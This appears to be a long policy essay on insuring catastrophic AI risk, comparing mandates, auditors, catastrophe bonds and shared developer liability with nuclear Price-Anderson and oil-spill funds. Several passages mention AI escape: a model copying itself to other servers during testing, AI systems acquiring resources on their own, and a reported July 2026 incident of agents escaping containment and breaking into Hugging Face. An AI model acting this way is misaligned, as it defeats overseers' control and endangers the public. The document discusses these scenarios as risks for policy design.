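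Trout tries to explain why the results differ. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, though he says he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it. He starts from the premise that insurers can improve on a firm's own decisions only where something already distorts them, such as the firm's inability to pay for the harm or a race with its rivals. Customers usually punish a company that sells them dangerous goods, so insurers can add little there and more when the victims are strangers, as with a reactor meltdown or an AI model that escapes during testing.

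How much insurers add to safety in practice depends first on whom they insure and for how much. Inspecting one large company costs an insurer less than inspecting thousands of small ones with the same total cover. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more of an insurer's attention. Insurers also have more reason to prevent large, rare losses, because they cannot wait to see how claims turn out when a single claim could bankrupt them. Trout finds this pattern in studies of pollution insurance, where cover for routine pollution seems to have made firms less careful or helped only slightly, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

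Insurers do badly with harm that takes decades to appear. Asbestos claims arrived so long after the exposure that some of the insured firms no longer existed, and higher premiums came too late to change anyone's behaviour. Insurers also do badly with dangers nobody has thought of. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, but business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. This is a serious weakness in insuring against catastrophes from a new technology, although Trout points out that governments did not foresee the lockdowns either.

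An insurer's incentive to prevent accidents also depends on who owns it and how much competition it faces. A mutual, which its policyholders own, gains directly when they have fewer accidents, and even sceptics accept that specialist insurers can reduce losses. In a crowded market, a rival can wait until an insurer has made a customer safer and then offer that customer a lower premium, so a monopolist keeps more of the benefit. Under negligence rules, however, a monopolist may prefer low safety standards, because courts tend to judge a firm by what its industry normally does, and raising the industry's standard would expose all the insurer's other customers to claims. Trout prefers strict liability partly for this reason and partly because it leaves lawyers fewer arguments to win, so an insurer that wants to cut its losses has to prevent accidents.

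On this basis, Trout proposes a narrow mandate for AI. Only a few frontier developers would have to insure, and only against named catastrophes such as attacks on infrastructure or the use of models to make biological weapons. Insurers could not exclude those events. Developers could not meet the requirement with a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers its own parent, because a captive would not be an independent check. Trout compares this with a law requiring a wide range of companies to carry perhaps $100 million of general AI cover. Insurers would sell that readily, but they would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them and put little effort into studying the rest.

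The narrow version has a supply problem, because insurers probably would not sell much more than $500 million of coverage. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) prefers that AI developers form a mutual. If they will not, the government could make insurers create a joint pool like American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), probably at higher premiums. A mutual could borrow the developers' engineers, who know more about the risk than any insurer does, but the companies it was supposed to restrain would own it. Trout answers that no single member would control the board. That would stop one developer from bending the rules, but the members could still agree to keep the rules loose.

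Nuclear power is Trout's best evidence. He reports that in the 1970s insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report estimated once in 20,000 years. Serious safety incidents have since fallen by more than 90%, and Trout credits insurers with a good part of the drop. But the regulator was also working to improve safety throughout this period. In 1988, for instance, it asked every operator to search its own plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement was due to insurers.

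### The lesson from cyber insurance

According to Trout, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in a 2025 paper on cyber insurance and AI that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that rewards safer firms. Cyber insurers found it hard to tell well-defended companies from badly defended ones, so they based premiums mostly on things they could easily check, such as a company's size and sector. After a breach, some insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because a written report might later be used as evidence of negligence. This made the insurer less likely to have to pay damages, but the company learned less about how the attackers got in.

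Trout accepts much of this and replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they generally refuse cover to companies without certain protections, such as a second login step. He also thinks crude prices are better than none. A premium based on the scale of a company's operations makes growth more expensive, so a developer has a reason to deploy its models more slowly and less widely.

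Even so, a premium that ignores precautions is the flat premium in the last column of the table, under which the $50 billion firm would still not pay for the precaution. Scale of deployment may also be a poor guide to some of the worst risks. One of Trout's own examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing, before any customer has used it. A premium based on sales would not reflect that danger at all, though one based on the computing power used in training might reflect some of it.

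Both sides agree that insurance needs help from legislators. Laws that force companies to disclose breaches have reduced cyber insurers' incentive to hide them, and Trout wants similar disclosure rules for AI.

### Insurers in place of hired auditors

Private auditing is an alternative to insurance in the United States. Under several proposals, the government would license independent organizations to check AI developers against official safety goals. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such auditors, and Connecticut has approved a pilot scheme with up to five of them. Weil (2026) objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers would usually choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies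 did before the 2008 financial crisis.

A government that hires auditors because it lacks expertise would need that same expertise to police them. Weil would have developers buy liability insurance instead. The insurer would assess the developer, using its own specialists or a hired evaluator, and would pay if the assessment was wrong. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed ordinary conduct rules.

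Product testing seems to count against Weil's argument, because manufacturers have long paid Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, to certify their goods, and its mark is widely trusted. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, because they paid for fires caused by electrical equipment. Manufacturers can pay for the tests today without corrupting them, he adds, because buyers want products that will not hurt them. Buyers of access to an AI model have less reason to worry about harm to strangers.

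Weil expects insurers to write one-year policies and to reassess a developer when it starts a major training run or publicly releases a model's weights. They could base premiums on the computing power used in training, safety tests and the extent of deployment, and charge more when a developer's systems are hard to evaluate. He argues that this would reward developers for being transparent.

Insurers also want developers' business, however. Trout notes that insurers entering a new market may charge too little to win customers, and that an underwriter may leave the losses from slow-developing harms to a successor. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, an underwriter could underprice it for a whole career without seeing a claim. Weil admits that premiums will not reflect catastrophes whose losses exceed the insurer's capital, because the insurer could not pay for them either.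 He would therefore require insurers to publish their risk assessments, hold them accountable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the extreme cases.

Weil thinks insurers are most useful for reasonably likely accidents that private capital can pay for, while Trout thinks they work hardest on rare disasters. These views are partly compatible. A specialist insurer liable for up to $2 billion would have good reason to study any accident that could cost it that much. But because it would never pay more than $2 billion, it would gain nothing from a precaution that only reduced the damage from $500 billion to $3 billion.

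Weil answers that the same precautions prevent both kinds of accident. He points to the July 2026 incident in which weak safeguards and failed containment let OpenAI's agents escape and break into the AI company Hugging Face. He expects the gravest scenarios to begin with the same failures. That is plausible when a developer loses control of a model, but less so when someone quietly uses a model to design a pathogen.

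### The market for AI cover in 2026

Frontier developers cannot currently buy the policies that either writer has in mind. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says that Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, a ninth of the cover that one nuclear site carries. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that the biggest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it.

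If the companies want insurance to protect what they already own, their interest is consistent with Shavell's finding that judgment-proof firms have little reason to insure. Anthropic and OpenAI are planning to sell shares to the public, face lawsuits over chatbots and copyright, and have investors to reassure. None of that gives them a reason to buy cover beyond the value of their own assets, which is the cover a mandate would add.

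Companies must list the risks they face before selling their shares. According to the National Law Review, Anthropic warns in its registration statement that any single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry as a whole, may lack the capacity or expertise to provide matching cover after a catastrophic AI incident. Companies tend to mention every danger in such statements, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but insurers and brokers say much the same about this one.

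Most insurers have not yet decided what to do about AI. The broker Aon estimates that in more than 90 per cent of cases where insurance covers an AI risk, the policy neither includes nor excludes it explicitly. Insurers may therefore have to cover losses they did not price into their premiums. In 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI, and AIG and Chubb are among the companies that could adopt them. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a step backwards and that it will advise clients to use other insurers if they do.

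RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) examined AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings with regulators. The most common incidents involved false or misleading information, while the lawsuits were mostly about intellectual property. RAND also identified five ways in which AI could cause losses under many kinds of policy at once. Insurers worry about this more than any single claim because they rely on most of their customers not having losses at the same time. If thousands of businesses use the same few models, one fault could cause losses for all of them.

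*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is more hopeful about ordinary commercial cover. It argues that policies with limits in the billions could exist by 2030 if the industry shares data on incidents, agrees on standards and learns to model large losses. For catastrophes from frontier AI, it suggests separate arrangements, which could include a developers' mutual, government backstops and catastrophe bonds.

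### Catastrophe bonds and the event that triggers them

A catastrophe bond lets investors take the place of an insurer. The company that wants protection sets up a separate legal entity, which sells the bond and keeps the investors' money in safe assets. The company pays the investors a yearly sum, called a coupon, which works like a premium. If a disaster defined in the contract occurs, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for it, and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise they get their money back when the bond ends. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Because investors provide the money at the start, victims do not depend on an insurer staying solvent after the disaster.

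AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that frontier developers issue such bonds, which regulators could make a condition of a licence. Each developer's coupon would have a fixed part and a part tied to an independent index of its safety practices, so that safer companies paid less. The proposal assumes expected losses of 2 per cent of the investors' money each year, and that investors would want a further four to six times that amount for taking on such an uncertain risk, which gives a coupon of 10 to 14 per cent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million.

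The proposal treats this as a starting point and estimates that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. The 2 per cent is a guess, since nobody has the loss records to check it. A serious AI disaster would probably cause AI companies' shares to fall, so investors could lose money on the bonds and on their other holdings at the same time. Bonds covering most natural disasters do not have this drawback. Investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but they would presumably want a higher coupon to cover the cost.

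Defining the event that makes the bond pay is harder for AI than for a storm. A bond for hurricane damage can use wind speed, which weather stations measure whether or not anyone sues. AI Frontiers considers three kinds of trigger for AI, including court awards and instrument readings. If the bond pays when a court awards damages, it pays for the right events, but victims may wait years. If it pays when instruments record a specified event, such as an AI system gaining access on its own to more than a set amount of resources, it pays quickly. But a model might cross that threshold without hurting anyone, and a terrorist could use a model to plan an attack without the model crossing it.

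The bond could also pay out when the whole industry's AI losses pass a certain total, so nobody would have to prove which company caused them. However, a careless developer's losses would use up money that careful ones had helped to provide. The shared trigger would therefore take away the incentive to be careful, and the safety index would have to restore it. Someone would still have to decide which losses AI had caused, and courts and insurers already disagree about this in much smaller cases.

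As a compromise, the money could move into a locked account when a measured event occurred, and a court could release it after confirming who was liable. This would stop investors from taking their money back during the case, though victims would still wait for the judgment. Someone would also have to notice the event. Hurricane bonds can rely on weather stations that the issuers do not own, whereas a developer would hold most of the records showing what its model had done. An outside inspector would therefore need access to those records from the day the bond was sold.

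## Billing the whole industry after an accident

American nuclear operators rely mainly on a promise to pay after an accident, which costs them almost nothing beforehand, whereas an insurance policy or a catastrophe bond needs somebody to commit capital in advance. Each operator has agreed to pay a share of the damage if an accident at any large reactor in the country exhausts the site's own insurance. Insurers call these payments retrospective premiums, and they make up about 97 per cent of the money that the Price-Anderson Act would provide for victims. Congress introduced this requirement in 1975, and over the next seven years it replaced a federal guarantee dating from 1957.

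### From a federal guarantee to an industry pledge

In 1957 Congress wanted companies to enter nuclear power and accident victims to be able to collect compensation. Power companies and equipment suppliers said they would probably stay out unless the law limited their liability. The Price-Anderson Act capped liability for one accident at $560 million (about $5 billion in 2019 money), with $60 million coming from insurers and up to $500 million from the government.

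Arceneaux and colleagues explain that two later changes ended the government's guarantee. In 1965 Congress decided that each extra dollar of private insurance would reduce the guarantee by a dollar. In 1975 it required the owners of large reactors (those generating at least 100 megawatts of electricity) to promise up to $5 million per reactor towards any accident that exceeded the site's insurance, so each new large reactor reduced the government's share by $5 million. When the regulator licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the owners' promises reached $400 million. Together with the site's insurance, which had risen to $160 million, they equalled the old cap.

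The cap had not changed in 25 years, and inflation had cut its value by about 70 per cent. From 1982 it rose by $5 million with each new reactor. Congress raised it much further in 1988 by increasing the maximum retrospective premium to $63 million per reactor, a compromise between compensating victims and not overburdening the industry. Congress raised the maximum again in 2005, to $95.8 million, and the regulator now adjusts it for inflation every five years.

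| Year | Site's own insurance | Industry pledge | Federal guarantee for large reactors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1982 | $160 million | $400 million | None | $560 million |
| 1988 | $200 million | $7.1 billion | None | $7.3 billion |
| 2020 | $450 million | $12.9 billion | None | $13.4 billion |
| 2025 | $500 million | $15.8 billion | None | $16.3 billion |

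The amounts are not adjusted for inflation. The government's authority to bring new reactors into the scheme was due to expire at the end of 2025. Arceneaux and colleagues had recommended a ten-year extension so that Congress could soon review the effects of plant closures and new reactor designs. In 2024 Congress extended it by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

### Who pays, and what victims must prove

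An industry can pay for one member's accident only if the law settles which member had the accident and what it owes. Price-Anderson does this by channelling claims to the plant's operator. The Paris and Vienna conventions, two treaties on nuclear liability from the early 1960s, use legal channelling, under which victims can hold only the operator liable. American law uses economic channelling. A court may still find the maker of a faulty valve liable, but the money comes from the operator's insurance and the industry pledge. At Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, this arrangement protected the designers, equipment vendors and maintenance firms as well as the owners. The drawback is that reactor owners across the country could have to pay for a supplier's mistake while the supplier paid nothing.

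The operator's waiver of its legal defences dates from 1966, when many states still required victims of a nuclear accident to prove negligence. It applies when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, decides that an accident has released substantial radiation beyond the site and has caused or will probably cause substantial damage off the site. Defendants then cannot argue that they took proper care, that the victim was partly to blame, or that they are immune as a public body or charity. Victims must still prove their injury or damage, the amount of the loss, and that radiation from the accident caused it.

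Defendants can still object that a victim sued too late. Victims have three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the injury and its cause. The law originally also set a limit of ten years from the accident, which Congress extended to 20 in 1975 and abolished in 1988. Under either limit, a person whose cancer appeared 25 years after the accident could have lost the claim before falling ill. Even now, such a person would struggle to show that radiation caused the cancer, because the waiver removes arguments about fault but not the need to prove causation.

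### The bill for a $10 billion accident

The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Price-Anderson Act* (February 2025) describes the current terms. Each site must carry $500 million of insurance. Above that, each reactor's owner owes an equal share of the damage, up to about $158 million per reactor for one accident and no more than $24.7 million in any year. If claims exceed the insurance and these payments combined, the owners also pay a surcharge of up to 5 per cent. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025) gives the same main figures. It counts 95 reactors in the pool, of which 94 are operating and one, San Onofre 1 in California, has shut down.

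Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage to the public. The site's insurance pays the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors split the remaining $9.5 billion, which comes to $100 million per reactor. Because of the yearly limit, they would pay $24.7 million per reactor in each of the first four years and the last $1.2 million in the fifth. The industry would pay about $2.3 billion in the first year, so with the insurance money victims could receive about $2.8 billion that year, a little over a quarter of their losses, unless somebody lent the rest.

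The operator that had the accident would pay the same $100 million per reactor as every other operator. If it owned one reactor, it would bear about 1 per cent of the damage to the public, even if it could afford far more. Losing its reactor and having to clean up the site would give it strong reasons to take care. But once the damage to the public exceeded $500 million, each further $1 billion would cost the operator only about $10.5 million.

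Victims might also have to wait for the courts. If a court finds that claims may exceed the money in the two layers, no more than 15 per cent of that money can be paid out until the judge approves a plan for dividing it. The plan must reserve something for people whose illnesses have not yet appeared, so that earlier claimants do not use up the fund. Waiting for the plan delays payment to people who can already prove their losses.

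The pledge also depends on the number of operating reactors, which fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020. The NRC has let owners withdraw retired reactors from the pool, and under the 2025 terms each withdrawal removes up to $166 million, including the surcharge. New designs may add little to the pool. Reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts, such as the 77-megawatt units that NuScale Power wants to group in sixes, stay outside it, and the government still guarantees claims above their insurance up to a total of $560 million. A plant with several reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts counts as one reactor if its total capacity is 1,300 megawatts or less.

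### A pledge that nobody has called in

No American accident has yet required money from the industry pledge. The nuclear insurers recorded claims for 243 alleged incidents between 1957 and 2018 and paid about $522 million in losses and expenses. Three Mile Island accounted for $71 million of that, the most for any accident. Insurers had $140 million of cover for the plant at the time, according to the NRC, so the claims used about half.

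The site's insurance worked well after that accident. The insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours after the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. Adjusters advanced money for food, lodging and travel and asked families to return whatever they did not spend, and some returned several thousand dollars in total. The insurers also paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. But the last lawsuit ended only in 2003, 24 years after the meltdown, and $29 million of the $71 million went to expenses rather than compensation.

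This record is little evidence of how the industry would handle a $10 billion bill. Three Mile Island released very little radiation, and most of its cost was on the plant site, where Price-Anderson does not apply. The clean-up took about 12 years and cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid in claims and expenses. A much larger bill is possible, since the damage from Fukushima far exceeded the American total. Owners have accepted the pledge for half a century, but none has had to pay it.

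### Whether the owners could pay

The NRC checks every year whether each owner could pay its share, usually from evidence of the owner's cash flow. The agency has also studied the question across the industry since 1976, when it published a paper by Ronald Melicher, a professor at the University of Colorado. He used the accounts of four utilities to calculate how a bill of $3 million or $5 million per reactor would affect their earnings and their ability to pay interest, and found that all four could pay without undue strain.

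The NRC has since repeated the exercise with larger bills. In 1979 it judged $10 million per reactor manageable and $20 million marginal. By 1998 it found little effect up to $50 million and unacceptable effects at $150 million. Arceneaux and colleagues report the latest version, which uses the 2018 accounts of eight companies. They found that seven of the companies could each afford a yearly maximum of between $20 million and $50 million per reactor. The present yearly limit of $24.7 million is near the bottom of that range.

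Companies with many reactors would find it hardest to pay. In 2018, Exelon's ownership shares added up to just over 17 reactors. A bill of $50 million per reactor would have cut its earnings per share by 37 per cent and left its income below twice its interest payments, the study's minimum acceptable level. At $150 million per reactor, Exelon would have made a loss. The current yearly limit would have cost it about $430 million, roughly a fifth of its earnings before tax. Exelon would probably have survived, because it had about $7 billion of cash left each year after paying dividends. This suggests that the yearly limit, although it slows payment to victims, also makes the pledge believable.

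Some of the study's other figures are less convincing. In its calculations, a bill of $5 million per reactor cuts FirstEnergy's earnings per share by 40 per cent. But the company had four reactors, and the total bill of $20 million would have taken little more than 1 per cent of its pre-tax earnings of about $1.5 billion. The comparison seems to mix two measures of earnings. The study also tests only one year's payment, although a large accident would bring bills for several years in a row. Bankruptcy affected two of the eight companies. FirstEnergy's power-generating subsidiary filed in March 2018, soon after the accounting year began, and Pacific Gas and Electric filed in January 2019, soon after it ended.

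A larger gap is that the study deducts the bill from an ordinary year's earnings, and the year after a meltdown would not be ordinary. When the report appeared in 2021, 19 of the 31 boiling water reactors in the United States used the same reactor and containment designs as the Fukushima units. If an accident led the NRC to close every reactor of one design, their owners would have to buy replacement power while paying for the accident. The pledge is therefore weakest if the accident exposes a fault that many plants share.

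### Whether the owners policed one another

A shared bill ought to give reactor owners a reason to watch each other, and the American industry has an unusually strong system for doing so. After Three Mile Island it set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which companies inspect one another's plants and share good practice. Trout, drawing on J. V. Rees's 1996 book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, reports that observers have found it very effective. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took the unusual step of passing them to the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

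The retrospective premiums are too small to give owners much reason to police one another's reactors. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of an accident that damages a reactor core at 5 per cent over ten years, apparently for all American plants together. If every such accident emptied the pool, each reactor would owe $166 million with a probability of about 0.5 per cent a year. That is an expected cost of about $830,000 a year, less than the $1.1 million that a site with one reactor pays on average for its own insurance. Even this estimate is far too high, since Three Mile Island damaged a core and never drew on the pool. An owner that persuaded another company to halve the danger at one reactor would save less than $5,000 a year for each reactor of its own, far less than the cost of sending inspectors.

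The dates also count against the explanation. The pledge was more than three years old when Three Mile Island melted down, but the owners created the institute only after the accident, which had cost them nothing under the pledge. Trout himself credits peer pressure, shared insurance, the constant threat of tighter regulation, and public trust so fragile that one company's accident could damage them all. He does not list retrospective premiums as a cause. An owner whose reactor might have to close because of another company's meltdown stands to lose much more than $166 million.

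Shared insurance probably had its effect through a different policy, which pays for stabilizing and cleaning up an operator's own reactor. The NRC began to require this cover after Three Mile Island, and each site must now carry at least $1.06 billion. The only seller is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that the operators own. Trout notes that its members must join the institute, so an operator that stopped taking part in the inspections would risk losing cover it needs to keep its plant running. The mutual can therefore threaten a particular company before an accident, whereas under the industry pledge every operator gets the same bill afterwards.

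### Billing AI developers for one another's catastrophes

Friedman proposes a similar pledge for frontier developers, which he calls shared residual liability. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the others would have to pay the rest. He takes the idea from the guaranty associations that American states run for insurers, in which the surviving companies cover a failed member's claims. Riskier developers would pay larger shares, under a formula that might use their computing power, model size and AI revenue.

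Friedman hopes the shared bill will slow the race between developers. Each would have a reason to negotiate safety standards with the others and accept outside audits. They would also have a reason to share tools that detect or restrain dangerous behaviour in a model, because a rival that used them would be less likely to cause a catastrophe that everybody had to pay for. Developers now gain little from building such tools for others, since the tools are easy to copy and hard to sell. Competition law might hinder this cooperation. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal, but suggests an explicit exemption to settle the matter.

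He also expects the developers to form a mutual to insure themselves against the new liability. Many of the largest American law firms insure one another even though they compete for the same clients. An AI mutual could offer basic cover to members that met minimum safety standards and more cover to those that exceeded them. This may be the most promising part of the proposal, because a mutual gave the nuclear operators' inspections much of their force after Three Mile Island. But the law would only give developers an incentive to form one, and they might decide not to.

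Friedman addresses moral hazard mainly through the payment trigger. The other developers would owe nothing until the responsible developer had exhausted its ability to pay, so that developer would bear as much of the loss as it does today. Under Price-Anderson, by contrast, the industry's pledge takes over at $500 million even if the operator could pay more. Under Friedman's trigger, the $50 billion firm from the earlier examples would still lose everything in a $500 billion catastrophe, so its incentive to buy the $100 million precaution would stay at $25 million a year.

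Friedman is not sure that other firms should always wait to pay until the responsible developer has used up its assets. A developer that has caused a disaster might be close to a breakthrough in safety, or its staff and models might pass to a less careful owner if it went bankrupt. He therefore considers other triggers: a fixed sum, a percentage of the firm's capacity, or a decision by a public authority. Each would bring back some moral hazard. If the $50 billion firm had to pay only half its assets before the others took over, the precaution would save it $12.5 million a year instead of $25 million. To offset this, Friedman would treat the others' payments as loans that the firm must repay, and deny it government grants and legal protections.

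His final answer is that some moral hazard would be useful. When a reckless firm leaves its losses to the public, its rivals have no financial reason to object. Under his scheme, the rivals would bear those losses, so they would press a firm harder to change the more reckless they thought it had become. Whether this works depends on how much each rival stands to save and whether it can apply pressure.

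### Five rivals and a $450 billion bill

Suppose the industry has six developers, each with $50 billion in assets and a separate 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. If one of them causes it and pays $50 billion, the remaining $450 billion comes to $90 billion for each of the other five, which is more than any of them has. If all five handed over all their assets, victims would receive $300 billion, or 60 per cent of their losses, compared with 10 per cent if the first firm paid alone. All six companies would be bankrupt.

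Facing that bill, each rival would lose $50 billion if another firm caused a catastrophe, so a precaution that halved the chance of one would save each rival $25 million a year. The five together would save $125 million, so they would come out ahead even if they paid the precaution's full $100 million cost themselves. Under the nuclear pledge, the same calculation gave a saving of less than $5,000 per reactor. A few companies facing very large bills have much more reason to police one another than 95 reactor owners whose bills have a low limit.

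An agreement among all six to take the precaution would leave them even better off. Each would spend $100 million a year and save $150 million, because every catastrophe it might have to pay for would be half as likely. But any one of them could then stop taking the precaution, save $100 million and lose only $25 million. The agreement would hold only if the members could detect and punish this. Nuclear inspectors can walk through a plant, and the utilities that built most American reactors served separate territories, so they had little to fear from showing one another how they ran their plants. AI developers would have to open their most valuable research to competitors or to an auditor they all trusted.

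Risk-weighted shares, the other part of Friedman's answer to moral hazard, would do less than he hopes in a catastrophe of this size. If one of the five rivals had a risk score half that of the others, its share of the $450 billion would fall from $90 billion to $50 billion, but it would still lose everything. The discount would matter in a $100 billion catastrophe, where the responsible firm would leave $50 billion unpaid and the lower-risk rival would owe about $5.6 billion instead of $10 billion. The whole scheme works best for catastrophes of around that size, because the rivals could pay in full and most of them would survive.

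Real developers may be worth more than $50 billion, but their value could disappear when they needed it. Suppose each rival had a stock market value of $300 billion and had to raise its $90 billion share of the bill by selling new shares. At the old price, the new investors would own 30 per cent of the company. If the catastrophe halved the price, they would own 60 per cent, and if it cut the price by 70 per cent, the whole company would be worth only as much as its share of the bill. A fall that large is plausible because investors would expect governments to restrict or shut down the most capable models, customers to leave, and other developers' systems to have the same weakness. The bill would push the price down further. Developers that sold only AI would also have no other income to borrow against, unlike those that belonged to a larger company with, say, a big advertising business.

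A reactor owner faces a weaker form of the same problem, since people still need electricity after a meltdown and most plants would probably keep running. Price-Anderson also protects owners with a yearly limit and a cap, which critics call a subsidy. Friedman's basic scheme has neither. At a Senate hearing in 2002, a representative of the nuclear insurers said that without a cap very few utilities, if any, would agree to pay for an accident on the other side of the country. Without a cap, a developer might prefer to move abroad or leave the business before an accident rather than face an unlimited bill for its rivals' accidents, and a reactor owner cannot easily do either.

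A yearly limit would make it easier for the developers to pay but would delay compensation. At $5 billion a year, each rival would need 18 years to pay $90 billion. Victims would depend on five companies in a fast-changing industry all staying in business that long, unless the government paid first and collected from the developers later.

The scheme also depends on a court finding somebody liable, as Friedman acknowledges. In the earlier example of terrorists who use two companies' models, a court might find that neither company legally caused the harm, and there would then be no unpaid judgment for the others to cover. Liability is easier to assign after a nuclear accident because the radioactive material usually comes from one known plant. Trout would adapt the nuclear approach by defining a "Critical AI Occurrence", using criteria such as the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure,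 and whether the harm involved weapons of mass destruction or vital infrastructure. The developer alone would be liable for such an event, without proof of fault, so it could not avoid paying by blaming companies that had built products on its model. But this rule would not settle which of two developers should pay when terrorists had used both their models. Until a court decided that, nobody would know who owed the first $50 billion and who owed the rest.

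## Collecting a levy before an accident

A fund that already holds money can pay victims while courts are still deciding who owes what. The United States created one for oil spills in 1986 and began collecting a tax to finance it in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. More than 120 countries belong to a separate scheme for tanker spills, which collects most of its money after an accident. Both schemes have paid claims for decades, so researchers can compare collecting money before an accident with collecting it afterward.

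### Nine cents a barrel

Oil companies paid into the American fund, the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, through a tax on each barrel, whether or not any of their oil had ever spilled. The rate began at 5 cents and rose to 9 cents by 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). The refinery operator pays the tax on crude oil delivered to a refinery, and the importer pays it on foreign products such as petrol, according to the trade association NEFI's *Oil Spill Tax To Expire December 31, 2025* (2025). The tax raised about $500 million a year, according to Planetizen's *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Reenacted* (2018), which cites the Congressional Research Service.

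Nobody owes the oil spill tax in 2026. Congress has let it lapse four times, at the end of 1994, 2017, 2018 and 2025. The first gap lasted more than eleven years, the second about two months and the third a year, so the tax was not in force for at least 12 of the 36 years from 1990 to 2025. Refiners and importers now owe only 18 cents a barrel, which goes to Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, according to the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026). In June 2026 The Tax Adviser still described the oil spill tax as expired, but noted that Congress had revived it before.

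The fund can cover its spending without the tax for now. Its balance grew from $485 million in financial year 2006 to $9.6 billion at the end of financial year 2024. It earned $362 million in interest in 2024, and its interest has recently exceeded what the government spends from it. Whether that is enough depends on the size of any future spill. The Congressional Research Service reports both the argument that a fund this large needs no more tax and the argument that one very large spill could still threaten it.

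The government cannot spend the whole balance on one accident. Congress set a limit of $1 billion per spill in 1990 and later raised it to $1.5 billion, of which at most $750 million can pay for damage to natural resources. The balance would cover six spills at that limit. The government can also draw at most $150 million a year unless Congress approves more in the annual budget.

### One claim on the fund

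Suppose a barge leaks oil near a harbour, and the harbour authority spends $200,000 on floating barriers to keep the oil out. The U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG National Pollution Funds Center Claims Division* counts this spending as a removal cost, which the law allows the authority to recover. The authority normally has to bill the barge's owner or operator (the "responsible party") first. If that party denies liability, or 90 days pass without a settlement, the authority can sue or claim on the fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)*.

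If the authority chooses the fund, it deals with the National Pollution Funds Center, a Coast Guard office, instead of a court. It must supply the evidence the center's director considers necessary, such as records of the spill and of the spending. It does not have to prove that the barge owner was careless, because the 1990 Act makes spillers strictly liable, with a few exceptions such as acts of war.

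After paying the $200,000, the government can seek repayment from the barge's owner and return whatever it recovers to the fund. If the owner is bankrupt, the companies that paid the tax bear the loss through the fund. The fund also covers costs above the owner's liability cap, and an owner that has paid more than its cap can claim the excess from the fund.

The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills* explains that federal responders can draw on the fund immediately to clean up a spill. A budget notice in OpenOMB's *Oil Spill Recovery* records that the government advanced extra emergency money to continue the clean-up after an explosion in August 2025 at Smitty Supply, a Louisiana lubricant company. The fund thus lends money to the spiller on behalf of people who cannot wait, and it resembles insurance only when the spiller cannot or need not repay.

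### Shipowners first, oil buyers second

Tankers often belong to companies with few other assets, and the ship itself may have sunk by the time claims arrive. The international scheme for oil pollution therefore provides three layers of compensation. *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) sets out these layers and the treaties behind them. It is published by the IOPC Funds, the London-based bodies that run the second and third layers.

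The first layer of compensation comes from the shipowner, who is strictly liable. Owners whose tankers carry more than 2,000 tons of oil must insure that liability and keep a certificate on board, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. In return, the treaty caps what the owner owes according to the size of the ship, from about £4.6 million for a small tanker to about £92 million for the largest, at the December 2025 exchange rate. An owner loses the cap only by causing the damage on purpose, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably happen.

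The second layer, the 1992 Fund, tops up the owner's payment to a total of about £208 million. Countries that want more can join the Supplementary Fund, which raises the total to about £767 million. The table shows how the layers would divide £500 million of damage from a tanker with a gross tonnage of 50,000.

| Who pays | Maximum for this spill | Share of £500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner's insurer | £34 million | £34 million |
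| 1992 Fund | £174 million | £174 million |
| Supplementary Fund | £559 million | £292 million |

If the same spill reached a country outside the Supplementary Fund, compensation would be capped at £208 million and each victim would receive about 42 per cent of their loss.

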